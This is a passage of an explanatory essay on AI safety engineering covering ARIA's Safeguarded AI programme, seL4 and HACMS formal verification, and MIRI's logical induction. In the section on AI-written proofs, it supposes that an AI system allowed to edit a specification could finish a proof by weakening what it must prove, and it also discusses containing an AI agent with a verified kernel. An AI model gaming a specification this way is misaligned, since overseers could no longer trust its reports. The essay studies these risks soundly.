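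The proof search would then look for a certificate, such as a supermartingale certificate, which gives every possible state of the grid a danger score that is never negative. The score must be at least 1 in every unsafe state and at most 0.0001 in every permitted starting state, and it must never rise on average from one moment to the next while the controller is running. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.0001. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever holding £10,000. Finding a suitable score for a large network is very hard, but checking a proposed one is much easier.

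The checker would receive the world model, the specification, the network and the score, and return either an acceptance or an error. If it accepted them, operators could connect the controller to the real grid, with a monitor comparing incoming measurements against the model. In a variant Dalrymple describes, the controller may take an action only if a simpler backup controller could very likely return the grid to a stable state afterwards.

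### Guaranteed safe AI and the objections to it

Safeguarded AI belongs to a wider approach, guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and others set out in a May 2024 paper, *Towards guaranteed safe AI*. People already expect critical infrastructure to meet strict engineering standards. The case for the approach is that an AI system that could do as much damage should meet similar standards, and that tests on a sample of inputs can't show that it does. Certificates would also be useful politically, because rival companies or governments could check each other's without having to trust each other's experts.

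Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. The proof is about the model, so if the model of the grid omits the fact that 50,000 home batteries all respond to the same price signal, the checker may accept a controller that causes a blackout. A grid model that is accurate on ordinary days could also be wrong during a storm. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of the literature on learned world models, Yu (2026) concluded that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions.

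Defenders reply that a model can be incomplete and still support a useful guarantee. Engineers use approximate models and generous margins to build bridges that last for generations. In Dalrymple's design, the world model can include a range for an unknown quantity without specifying which values are likely, and the guarantee must then hold for the worst value in the range. The monitor is meant to detect when the real grid leaves that range. This reply is good for grids but much weaker for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because the world model would have to cover what all of them might do with the assistant's answers. Dalrymple's own criteria for early applications exclude subjects where scientists lack a solid shared understanding.

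Harm is also difficult to specify. Suppose a failing power line is about to black out a city and injure 1,000 people. The AI controller saves the city by cutting off one suburb, where one person is injured who would otherwise have been fine. Dalrymple's formula counts this as a failure, just as if the controller had injured that person for no reason. If "doing nothing" means leaving the grid with no controller, almost everyone would have come to harm anyway, so the formula permits almost anything the controller does. The time period also matters, because if operators renewed a 1 in 10,000 limit every day, the chance of harm over a year could reach about 3.6%.

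People can fix each of these problems once they notice it, and the design includes audits of the specification, public deliberation about acceptable risk, and revisions when something goes wrong. The specification also only needs to describe the harms that matter in one application, which is far easier than describing human values in general. But automation may not do much to help people notice the problems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 38 studies and found that when AI models translate plain-language requirements into formal ones, the results usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on a wrong translation gives false assurance. Nora Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple as director, acknowledged in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard."

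*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises the more mathematical objection that no finite verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every system that complies with a policy, because some compliant cases are too complex for it. This matters less than it seems to, because a gatekeeper can reject some safe controllers as long as it never admits an unsafe one, and developers can train controllers that are easy to verify.

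They would probably have to, because a checker attached to an ordinary system may stop it from working. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a test of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers. Blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead the agents to finish their tasks safely. The machine-learning area was supposed to address this by training the controller and searching for its proof together.

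### The agreement the plan needed

Dalrymple also needed companies and governments to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, until those systems could defend people against dangerous AI made elsewhere. He hoped a successful demonstration would help persuade them that this was practical.

In a simplified game-theoretic model, Dalrymple estimated that such an agreement could become a rational choice if the restricted period lasted less than 15 years and the restricted systems earned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could earn. A later revision of Dalrymple's thesis put the current perception at 30 years and 3%, and the perception after a successful programme at 13 years and 6%. The situation would then resemble a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do too. These figures are guesses, but they explain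 why ARIA wanted a demonstration in an industry where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, since proving a toy system safe wouldn't have changed anyone's estimate of how much restricted systems could earn.

### The cancelled award

ARIA adjusted the plan before cancelling anything. It brought forward the applications work so that future users could shape the tools. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported nine teams in that area. Dalrymple also relaxed the standard for the machine-learning component. Besides strict bounds, he would accept probability estimates guaranteed to be correct only in the limit, as long as the method included adversarial training.

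In June 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call for proposals offered £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a single non-profit organization that would do all the machine-learning work in 2026 and 2027. The timetable shows how much a top-down programme can depend on its parts arriving in order. Theorists would hand over the definition of the modelling language in September 2026. Software teams would finish implementing it in August or September 2027, and the applications teams had to deliver products or real pilots by the end of that year. Unless preliminary versions were good enough to use, the machine-learning organization would spend most of its two years training models to write in a language whose software was unfinished.

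The call also asked applicants to predict their progress while accounting for general improvements in AI. Dalrymple soon raised his own forecast of those improvements. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he had expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed the same thing. He now expected many of the capabilities the award was meant to develop to "come online soon by default." He told colleagues he would more likely than not select none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could just stop.

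They stopped close to the 1 October application deadline, and ARIA published the interview on 28 November. The £18 million went to the scaffolding area, now renamed tooling. Stopping was also a loss for other people, since ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

Later evidence supports part of Dalrymple's forecast. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity proposals cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf language models wrote code and proved that it met the specification for 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Google DeepMind has since used AI agents to verify parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal in a four-week project, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. When the researchers tried older versions with known flaws,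 the agents identified the flaws and showed that those versions couldn't pass verification. Neither capability required ARIA to fund a dedicated machine-learning organization.

These results are about software, but the cancelled award also covered training neural networks so that people could certify their behaviour in a physical setting. AI companies have a strong commercial reason to make models better at writing correct code, and much less reason to make a grid controller that comes with a proof. The forecast looks right for proof search, but it is still unclear whether it holds for certifiable controllers. More capable AI agents might eventually build such controllers, but only if someone asks them to.

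### An easier component and a harder condition

In a second thesis, published in May 2026 under the old title *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann repeated that AI had progressed faster than expected and added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now focus on making society more resilient to advanced AI.

The plan had been wrong about both things, but the two errors affected it very differently. A design still works if one of its components turns out to be easier to obtain than expected. ARIA could have kept the grid demonstration, waited a year, and adapted whichever model was best by then. The mistake also cost little, because ARIA found it before awarding the £18 million.

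Without the agreement, there was much less reason to build the whole workflow. A certified controller would still be useful to a grid operator, but it wouldn't protect anyone from AI systems whose developers declined to use a gatekeeper. ARIA could only find out whether there would be an agreement by watching what governments and companies did. It couldn't have tested this with a prototype, the way Barnes and Christiano tested debate by having people play the part of the AI systems.

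According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available also failed. The 2025 call had described a secure facility that would contain frontier AI and release only narrower products with guarantees. Such a facility offers much less protection if people can get equally dangerous models elsewhere.

Fast progress may have caused all of these failures. It made proof search easier but left less time for an agreement that might have to last more than a decade. In Dalrymple's model, it could also make cooperation less attractive, because companies that accept restrictions give up more when unrestricted AI is worth more. Ammann lists the faster progress and the fading agreement as separate changes, so the connection between them is an inference from the first thesis.

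### Tools shaped by the old design

The programme kept most of its scaffolding work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of projects includes 22 theory teams, which together are meant to produce a single definition of the languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. Other teams are building software to store and check proofs, and interfaces that help people audit them. Ammann still uses a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing as an example of a specification.

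ARIA gave up the machine-learning organization and dropped the planned second round of funding for physical applications such as grids, although existing projects could finish and a few might get extensions. It also lost a planned test of whether the modelling language, proof search, training process and checker worked together. Under the first thesis, one working controller would have provided that test. The second thesis doesn't require any single demonstration to use all four.

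The new applications area begins with cybersecurity, where an earlier US defence programme, HACMS, had shown that formally verified software could withstand expert attackers. ARIA offered £20 million for three to six teams to build and verify software components, and for an independent "red team" to attack those components. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, the red team attacks it for a week, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing a new target. ARIA expects to choose harder targets as AI improves, so it no longer has to guess two years ahead which components will be difficult.

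Software also avoids much of the world-modelling problem. ARIA limits its claim to attacks that send data to a program, and excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems and compromised suppliers. Within those limits, people can in principle describe everything an attacker can do. The specification may still be incomplete, which is why ARIA pays the red team.

The programme is now mostly bottom-up, but its list of components comes from a top-down plan. Ammann compares its most ambitious aim to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which later became the basis of a whole software industry. She expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends, so the programme is betting on components whose eventual uses are still unknown. But the old design still explains why ARIA is paying for a language that can express neural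 controllers and probabilistic harm. The commenter who answered cousin_it in 2018 argued that a rough design is useful in this way even if nobody ever builds it.

The teams working on applications could easily end up not using the programme's tools. The theory teams want a language for systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks, while a team verifying a firewall can probably manage with Lean or another existing language. Ammann's letter invites the cybersecurity teams to use whatever tools they can get. If they succeed without ARIA's language, that will show that AI makes verification practical, but not that anyone needs the language. The software for storing and checking very large numbers of machine-written proofs looks like a safer investment, because every cybersecurity team could use it.

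Results so far are mostly theoretical. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two of the theory projects, published a paper in April 2026 on composing Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system settles into a stable state. By September 2026, ARIA had marked at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed on its *Funded projects* page. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, it still promised to announce the winners of the original cybersecurity call and invited further applications, with decisions due on 30 November 2026. A team that starts in December would have time for about six cycles before the projects end in November 2027.

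## Formally verified software, where parts are proved correct first

HACMS, the US defence programme that tested verified software against expert attackers, started with parts that already existed, whereas ARIA drew up a complete workflow and then looked for people to build the parts. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) names two existing parts that were crucial to the decision to fund the programme, because they suggested it had some chance of succeeding. One was CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run). The other was seL4, an operating-system kernel that a team at the Australian research institute NICTA finished verifying in 2009.

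The same paper lists eight verified systems, including a file system, a web browser and a garbage collector. In 2017, all except seL4 and CompCert were still research prototypes, which gives some idea of how often such parts are used in practice.

### What the seL4 proof establishes

A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware. It controls which memory each program can use and which programs can exchange messages, so a mistake in the kernel can undermine everything that runs on top of it. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved as much as they could, including most device drivers, out of the kernel and into ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that this left 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in the kernel.

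The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification sets out what each operation does but not how. An executable specification, which a tool translated from a prototype, adds the algorithms and data structures. The third is the C program itself. The team proved that every step the C program can take corresponds to a step in the executable specification, and that every step there corresponds to one in the abstract specification. Computer scientists call this refinement. People can therefore prove many security properties about the short abstract specification, such as that one program can't overwrite another's memory without permission, and know that they also hold for the C code. The proof also rules out crashes and infinite loops inside the kernel.

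But the code can only be as good as the specification. The abstract specification lets the scheduler, which chooses the program that runs next, pick any program that is ready, so a scheduler that picked the same program forever would satisfy it. The executable specification does require programs to take turns according to priority, but someone had to choose to include that rule. Klein and colleagues accept the cynic's remark that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code and much easier to think about, and that whole classes of bug are absent.

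Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which nine went on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 on seL4 itself. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, counts 7,500 lines of C in the verified part and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to take eight person-years including its proof, roughly twice their estimate for an ordinary kernel with no assurance.

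Student projects and a port to another processor had turned up 16 defects before the team began comparing the C code with the executable specification. The team found another 144 during the proof, many of them simple typing errors. According to the seL4 project's website, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. Developers have found small defects in every kind of unverified code that the kernel depends on.

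### What the proof takes for granted

The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- The assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The assembly code manages the processor's caches properly, and this has no side effects on the kernel.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a correct starting state.
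- The team has identified every condition needed for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs. The proof assistant checks the conditions on the list but can't tell whether the list is complete.
- No device writes directly to memory in a way that could damage the kernel.
- For the proof about keeping secrets, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak.

The developers know that the last of these is false, because the model leaves out timing and a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. Sison (2026) describes work on adding timing to the proofs, as well as a hardware problem that no software proof can solve. Earlier tests of x86 and ARM processors found that they lacked instructions for clearing some of their internal state, so programmers could not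 close some of the timing channels.

Later work has removed the need for some other assumptions. In 2009 the team had to trust the compiler, but for some processors an automatic tool now checks that the compiled program does what the C code does. A bottom-up project can keep improving in this way for years if it stays funded.

Proofs also make a component harder to change, which is a problem if its users want something slightly different. Small optimizations to seL4 took little effort to re-verify, and a new operation that combined several old ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. But adding a new kind of single-use permission for replying to messages broke assumptions throughout the kernel. That change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original proof effort.

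### Attacking a drone and a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, began HACMS by giving a "red team" of professional penetration testers six weeks with several vehicles and their source code. The testers took over a small quadcopter in flight by instructing it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer. The programme's other aircraft was the Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) says that the testers compromised the helicopter within an hour.

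Engineers then rebuilt the software in three 18-month phases, each ending with another attack. In the first phase, they rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any valid command it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The red team spent six weeks trying to break in by radio and failed.

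We can't tell from this result how much the proofs helped, because the original quadcopter didn't even encrypt its communications. Encryption and a safer programming language might have stopped most of the same attacks. The final aircraft had also been through several rounds of attack and repair, as DARPA (2025) describes the exercises as a way to find weaknesses in time to fix them.

The second phase was a better test of seL4. Real aircraft carry a lot of software that nobody will ever verify, so the engineers added a camera program running on Linux, an ordinary operating system, and used seL4 to isolate it from everything else. They gave the red team full administrator access to the Linux side, as if an attack had already succeeded. The red team destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but in six weeks they didn't get out of the Linux partition or disturb the flight.

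In February 2017, Boeing flew the helicopter with a safety pilot while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The seL4 developers' account, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, reports that the attacks compromised some subsystems but didn't affect safe flight, and that the pilot never touched the controls. Boeing's engineers had done most of the rebuilding, which suggests that people can use a verified component without being able to verify one.

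The rules barred the testers from touching the quadcopter or attacking its hardware. The engineers did not guarantee that messages would arrive, since anyone can jam a radio. They also treated every command from an authorized user as legitimate, including a command to crash. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system that nobody had verified, and the mission computer shielded it from the outside world. Within these limits, the red team found no memory corruption and no breach of isolation in the verified components.

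HACMS produced theorems about the kernel and some of the code that connects programs, safer versions of other components, and an argument for why these should be enough. It did not prove that either aircraft was secure. The seL4 developers say that the last step, from the theorems to the security of the whole aircraft, remained informal.

### Making the parts fit

Engineers can make that link more rigorous through assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part has a contract. The contract states what the part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Engineers must prove that each part keeps its contract, and show that every assumption follows from another part's guarantee or from a fact about the outside world that people are prepared to rely on.

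The word counter from earlier has a reader that passes on a file in chunks and a splitter that treats each chunk as a separate text.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The file doesn't change while the program reads it. | The chunks, joined in order, are the whole file, and none is longer than 4,096 characters. |
| Splitter | No word runs from one chunk into the next. | The counts for the chunks add up to the number of words in the file. |

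Even if programmers proved that both parts keep these contracts, the program would still count some words twice, because the splitter's assumption doesn't follow from the reader's guarantee. A word of 5,000 letters, for example, arrives in two chunks and counts as two words.

The obvious repair is to make the reader end every chunk at the end of a word or between words. It can do this within the 4,096-character limit only if no word is longer than that. Neither part can guarantee this, because it depends on the file, so it becomes an assumption of the whole program that the user has to satisfy. A novel will satisfy it, but a DNA sequence can run to millions of letters without a space, and the program may then produce nonsense even though it has been proved correct.

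Contracts can also go wrong by depending on each other in a circle. If the reader's contract required it to work only if the splitter worked, and the splitter's contract required it to work only if the reader did, both could fail from the start without violating either contract. The usual remedy is to require each part to take its next step correctly as long as the other has behaved correctly so far, so neither can be the first to fail.

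For HACMS, Cofer and colleagues used a tool called AGREE, which automatically tries to prove that the system's guarantee follows from the contracts of its parts. If it can't, it produces a counterexample like the 5,000-letter word. They used it to check that the helicopter would never act on a message from a ground station that lacked the authority to send it. A part can consist of smaller parts with their own contracts, so the method scales to large designs. But somebody must show by other means that the smallest parts keep their contracts, and sometimes the only evidence is testing.

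### Failures where parts meet

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight because of an assumption much like the one about long words. The official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to guidance software reused from Ariane 4. One routine, which Ariane 5 didn't need after lift-off, converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had left the conversion unprotected because the number would never get that large on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The number overflowed and shut down the backup guidance unit, then the active one, which ran the same software. The main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one side.

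Nobody had formally verified this software, but a proof that it worked on Ariane 4 wouldn't have saved Ariane 5. A written contract stating the routine's assumption that the number stays below 32,768 might have saved it, but only if an engineer had compared that assumption with the new flight path.

Verified software can still fail outside the parts that were proved correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues, found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers at once. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered. A typical bug in the connecting code occurs when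 a proof assumes each message arrives once, but the network sometimes delivers a message twice.

CompCert has a similar record. Fisher and colleagues describe a test in which John Regehr, a programming languages researcher, ran randomly generated programs through C compilers and reported 325 bugs. Those in CompCert were in a part its developer hadn't yet verified and in the model of the hardware. The proof did cover the compiler's middle stages, and six years of processor time revealed none of the errors there that Regehr had found in every other compiler.

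These cases are quite good evidence for both sides of the argument about proof. Proof removed nearly all the bugs from the code it covered, and people found the rest by looking at the proofs' assumptions.

### Whether safety belongs to the parts at all

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, makes a more radical objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, including the people who run it, and that a component on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The probable cause was a brief false signal from the landing legs as they unfolded, which was normal for legs of that kind. Following its specification, the software treated the signal as a touchdown and switched off the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs and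 the software both met their requirements, so proving that they did would not have prevented the loss.

One car safety standard lets engineers analyse a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a flat electric motor that might drive one wheel, a pair of wheels or a whole axle. The engineers had to consider every arrangement, which McDermid and colleagues found harder than analysing an actual design. Working bottom-up can therefore make safety analysis harder, even when the component is eventually used.

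People who verify software can accept most of this. The seL4 developers argue that a short list of explicit assumptions is far easier to check than many thousands of lines of code, and that engineers can then concentrate their testing on those assumptions. They never claim that their kernel makes a system safe. Contracts would also help with Leveson's example, in which the software assumed that a signal from the legs meant the lander had touched down. If engineers had tried to match that assumption with a guarantee from the people who built the legs, they would probably have discovered the false signal.

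This reply works only for hazards that someone has thought to put in a contract. HACMS could use it because the engineers wanted a fairly narrow guarantee that only authorized commands would reach the flight computer. They could enforce this through the layout of the software, without knowing what the camera program would do. The seL4 developers say the method gives diminishing returns when a property depends on many components or on very large ones. Partitioning the software cannot settle whether a helicopter should take off in a storm, because that depends on the weather, the pilot and the mission.

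Leveson's argument also helps explain why seL4 was a good component to build first. Its proof covers every possible behaviour of the programs running on top, whether they are well written, faulty or malicious. The proof assumes a fair amount about the hardware but almost nothing about the rest of the system, so it still holds when engineers move the kernel from a quadcopter to a helicopter. By contrast, the Ariane routine depended on one rocket's flight path. A researcher choosing which component to build before there is a design should prefer one that depends very little on the parts around it.

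### When AI systems write the proofs

Until recently, the main objection to verifying software was that it took too much expert work. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the most demanding tools still required PhD-level expertise, and a 2006 estimate had put the number of experts worldwide below 5,000. The benchmark that ARIA cited and Google DeepMind's work on Signal both suggest that AI models are now reducing the amount of expert work needed.

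The benchmark supplied a formal specification for every task, so it didn't test whether the models could work out what a program should do. The Signal project also provided some evidence about its specification, because one too weak to be useful would probably have let the flawed older versions of the protocol through. Testing a specification against known flawed versions is a sensible check for anyone who uses AI-written proofs, but it can only catch the kinds of mistake that people already know about.

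The seL4 figures give a rough estimate of how much human effort automating proof would save. Excluding the reusable tools, the kernel, its abstract specification and its proof took about 13.5 person-years, of which the abstract specification took four months, or 2.5%. If an AI system had written the proof with no human effort, the total would have fallen to about 2.5 person-years. The specification would still have taken four months, or 13% of the new total.

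Automating proofs with AI might even have made it harder to get the specification right. While proving that the executable specification matched the abstract one, the seL4 team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these fixed mistakes in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. People learned what was wrong with their specification by struggling to prove things about it. An AI system that writes the proofs for them can report what it finds, but if it may also edit the specification, it can finish the proof by weakening what it has to prove. So a person has to approve every change to the specification and understand the specification well enough to notice when a change matters.

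Faster proofs should help the bottom-up strategy most after a component is finished. The reply permissions that took the seL4 team a person-year might take an AI system days. Engineers could then adapt a verified component to a new design and keep it verified, which would reduce the risk of building one that doesn't quite fit.

### Why a neural network has no such specification

None of this makes it possible to verify a chatbot the way NICTA verified a kernel. Some programs, such as compilers, are easy to specify. A compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves as the source code specifies, and Fisher and colleagues think this is one reason CompCert took much less effort than seL4. A kernel is harder to specify, and seL4's abstract specification runs to 4,900 lines, but every term in it refers to something inside the machine, such as a memory address, a message or a permission.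 Whether a program wrote to memory it had no permission to use doesn't depend on anything outside the machine.

For a general-purpose AI model, the important terms in a specification refer to things outside the machine. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities by scientists from 11 countries, points out that some laboratory protocols are useful for both harmless and dangerous biology, and that a person can split a harmful task into steps that are each harmless. The same answer may therefore be safe for one user and dangerous for another, and a specification that mentions only the question and the answer can't distinguish the two cases. People also disagree about how AI systems should behave, and they change their minds.

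A proof about a trained network also has no obvious smaller statements to start from, because nobody writes the network's individual parts for a purpose. Developers choose the training data and the objective, and training then sets billions of numbers. Klein and colleagues could divide their proof by function because programmers had written each function for a purpose and could state what it was meant to do.

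People can still prove narrow properties of networks, such as that no sufficiently small change to the pixels of a particular photograph will change the label a network gives it. Song and colleagues also suggest extracting some of what a network has learned and turning it into ordinary verified code. They expect this to work for some skills but not others, just as a physicist can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one she uses to recognize her mother.

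The other option is to treat the network as HACMS treated the camera program, and use verified software to contain it. A kernel like seL4 could stop an AI agent from reading files or opening connections outside its permissions, whatever the agent was trying to do. That would be useful, and nobody would have to specify good behaviour. But the helicopter's engineers could tolerate false data from the camera program because the mission software checked the data before using it. A company that runs an AI research agent wants the agent's code and advice, and bad code or advice can leave through a channel the company deliberately opened.

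## The mathematical theory of agents, foundations laid before any design

The engineers who verified seL4 could write down what a kernel should do, but nobody has a comparable account of how an AI system should reason about the world and choose an action. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, set out to find one and called the work highly reliable agent design. An agent is anything that forms beliefs and acts on them to reach a goal. MIRI's researchers studied idealized agents, some of which would need impractical amounts of computing power, because they wanted to know what good reasoning is before anyone had to build it into a machine.

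MIRI announced the programme in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, divide it into four problems:

- Realistic world-models: how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself.
- Decision theory: how an agent should choose when copies of it, or people who can predict it, are making related choices.
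- Logical uncertainty: how an agent should assign probabilities to statements that follow from what it knows but would take too long to work out.
- Vingean reflection: how an agent can have good reason to trust a more powerful agent, such as its own improved successor, without simulating everything the other will think.

The agenda has separate chapters on making agents tolerate their designers' mistakes and on specifying what they should value, so even a complete theory of reasoning would leave part of the safety problem unsolved.

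This work is bottom-up, although it is abstract and has "design" in its name. MIRI had no design for a safe AI system that specified the inputs, outputs or required accuracy of a component for logical uncertainty. Nate Soares, who then led the institute, explained that MIRI chose the problem because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face it. He did not have in mind a particular failure that a solution would prevent. The team behind seL4 started with a kernel for a similar reason, since almost any computer system needs one. MIRI's components were concepts and theorems, which it hoped would eventually fit together.

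### Uncertainty about things that follow from what you know

In a talk about *Logical Induction* (2016), MIRI's best-known result, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues compare two questions. The first is whether a ten-sided die will show a 7. The chance is 10%, and a day of thinking doesn't change it. The second is whether the tenth digit of √10 is a 7. Someone with a minute to answer might again say 10%, but after a day of calculating they might say 1%, and with unlimited time they would say 0%.

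Standard probability theory does not allow that first 10%. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as likely as A. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If B is true, then A implies it, because in logic every statement implies every mathematical truth. A consistent reasoner must then be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The rules of probability therefore assume a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know.

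Mathematicians have opinions about unproved conjectures, and a programmer may be fairly sure that a program has no bug without checking every case. An AI system that plans ahead also has to guess at the results of calculations it has no time to run. Philosophers have discussed the problem of how to make such guesses since at least 1950, and Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a solution.

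### A stock market for mathematical statements

The solution treats beliefs as prices. For every statement in a formal language, there is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 30%, anyone can buy or sell its share for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly works through the consequences of some axioms and adds each statement it proves to a list.

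Traders are computer programs that try to make money from the reasoner's prices. Their computing time on day n must grow no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

This one condition rules out many kinds of bad reasoning. Suppose a reasoner prices Goldbach's conjecture at 30 cents and its negation at 60 cents. A trader can buy both for 90 cents, and one of them must pay $1. If the reasoner kept offering such prices, the trader would gain 10 cents each time without knowing what the conjecture says. So the two prices must eventually add up to $1.

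A price also can't swing back and forth forever. If it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader who held at most one share could gain at least 20 cents on every swing. If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share for each of many late digits and pay out on about one in ten, gaining an average of 5 cents per share. As long as no efficient program can predict those digits, the price has to approach 10 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the general argument that a logical inductor must learn every pattern that an efficient program can detect, because otherwise some trader would profit from it.

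It isn't obvious that such a reasoner can exist, since there are infinitely many traders. The proof constructs one:

1. List every possible trader and give each a budget, so that none can run up unlimited losses.
2. On day n, combine the first n traders into a single firm, with smaller stakes for traders further down the list.
3. Search for prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, whichever statements turn out to be true.

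The firm can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second, and so on, so its total gain never exceeds $1. Because the firm holds a fixed stake in each trader on the list, it would make unlimited money if any of them did, so none of them can.

The last step depends on a rule that traders change their orders gradually as prices change. With only one statement, the reasoner could raise the price while the firm wanted to buy and lower it while the firm wanted to sell. Because the orders change gradually, the firm stops trading at some price, unless it is still buying at $1 or selling at $0, where it can't profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many statements.

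The same rule deals with paradoxical statements such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, no price would be stable, because a low price makes the statement true and a high one makes it false. When orders have to change gradually, the price can settle very near 50 cents. Logical inductors can therefore have accurate beliefs about their own beliefs, which MIRI needed for its work on agents that reason about themselves.

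### What the result left undone

Garrabrant and colleagues built the algorithm to have two of the 17 properties: a computer can run it, and efficient traders can't exploit it. Ten others followed, including consistency in the limit and a tendency to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. This is good evidence that the no-exploitation condition captures something real about reasoning.

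They also call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow, and most of its guarantees concern what happens eventually, with no way to compute in advance how long that will take. If people could calculate the day by which the price of any provable statement must have passed any chosen level below $1, they could use the prices to write a program that decides whether any given statement is provable, which mathematicians have shown to be impossible. So a price of 60 cents on day one million may or may not be close to its final value.

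A logical inductor has no way to direct its computation toward a particular question, so an AI system that needed an answer about Goldbach's conjecture couldn't make it work on that. It also isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. An agent seems to need such answers to compare actions, since it has to consider what would happen if its own program produced an output it won't actually produce.

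Garrabrant and colleagues prefer to compare logical induction with Solomonoff induction, a 1964 theory of ideal prediction that no computer can run. Solomonoff induction consults many predictors, rewards the accurate ones and penalizes complexity. They point out that practical methods in statistics and machine learning share this basic idea, and they hoped logical induction would also lead to practical methods. In terms of the word counter example, they had proved that a certain routine could exist, but it was too slow to run and no program needed it.

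### The reasoning designers understand and the reasoning they don't

Jessica Taylor, who worked on logical induction at MIRI, explained why people worried about safety should want such a theory. She distinguished top-level reasoning, which a system does in a way its designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and which designers by default don't understand. In AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, the top level includes a search through possible moves and the procedure for training by self-play. The computation the trained network does to judge a position is subsystem reasoning.

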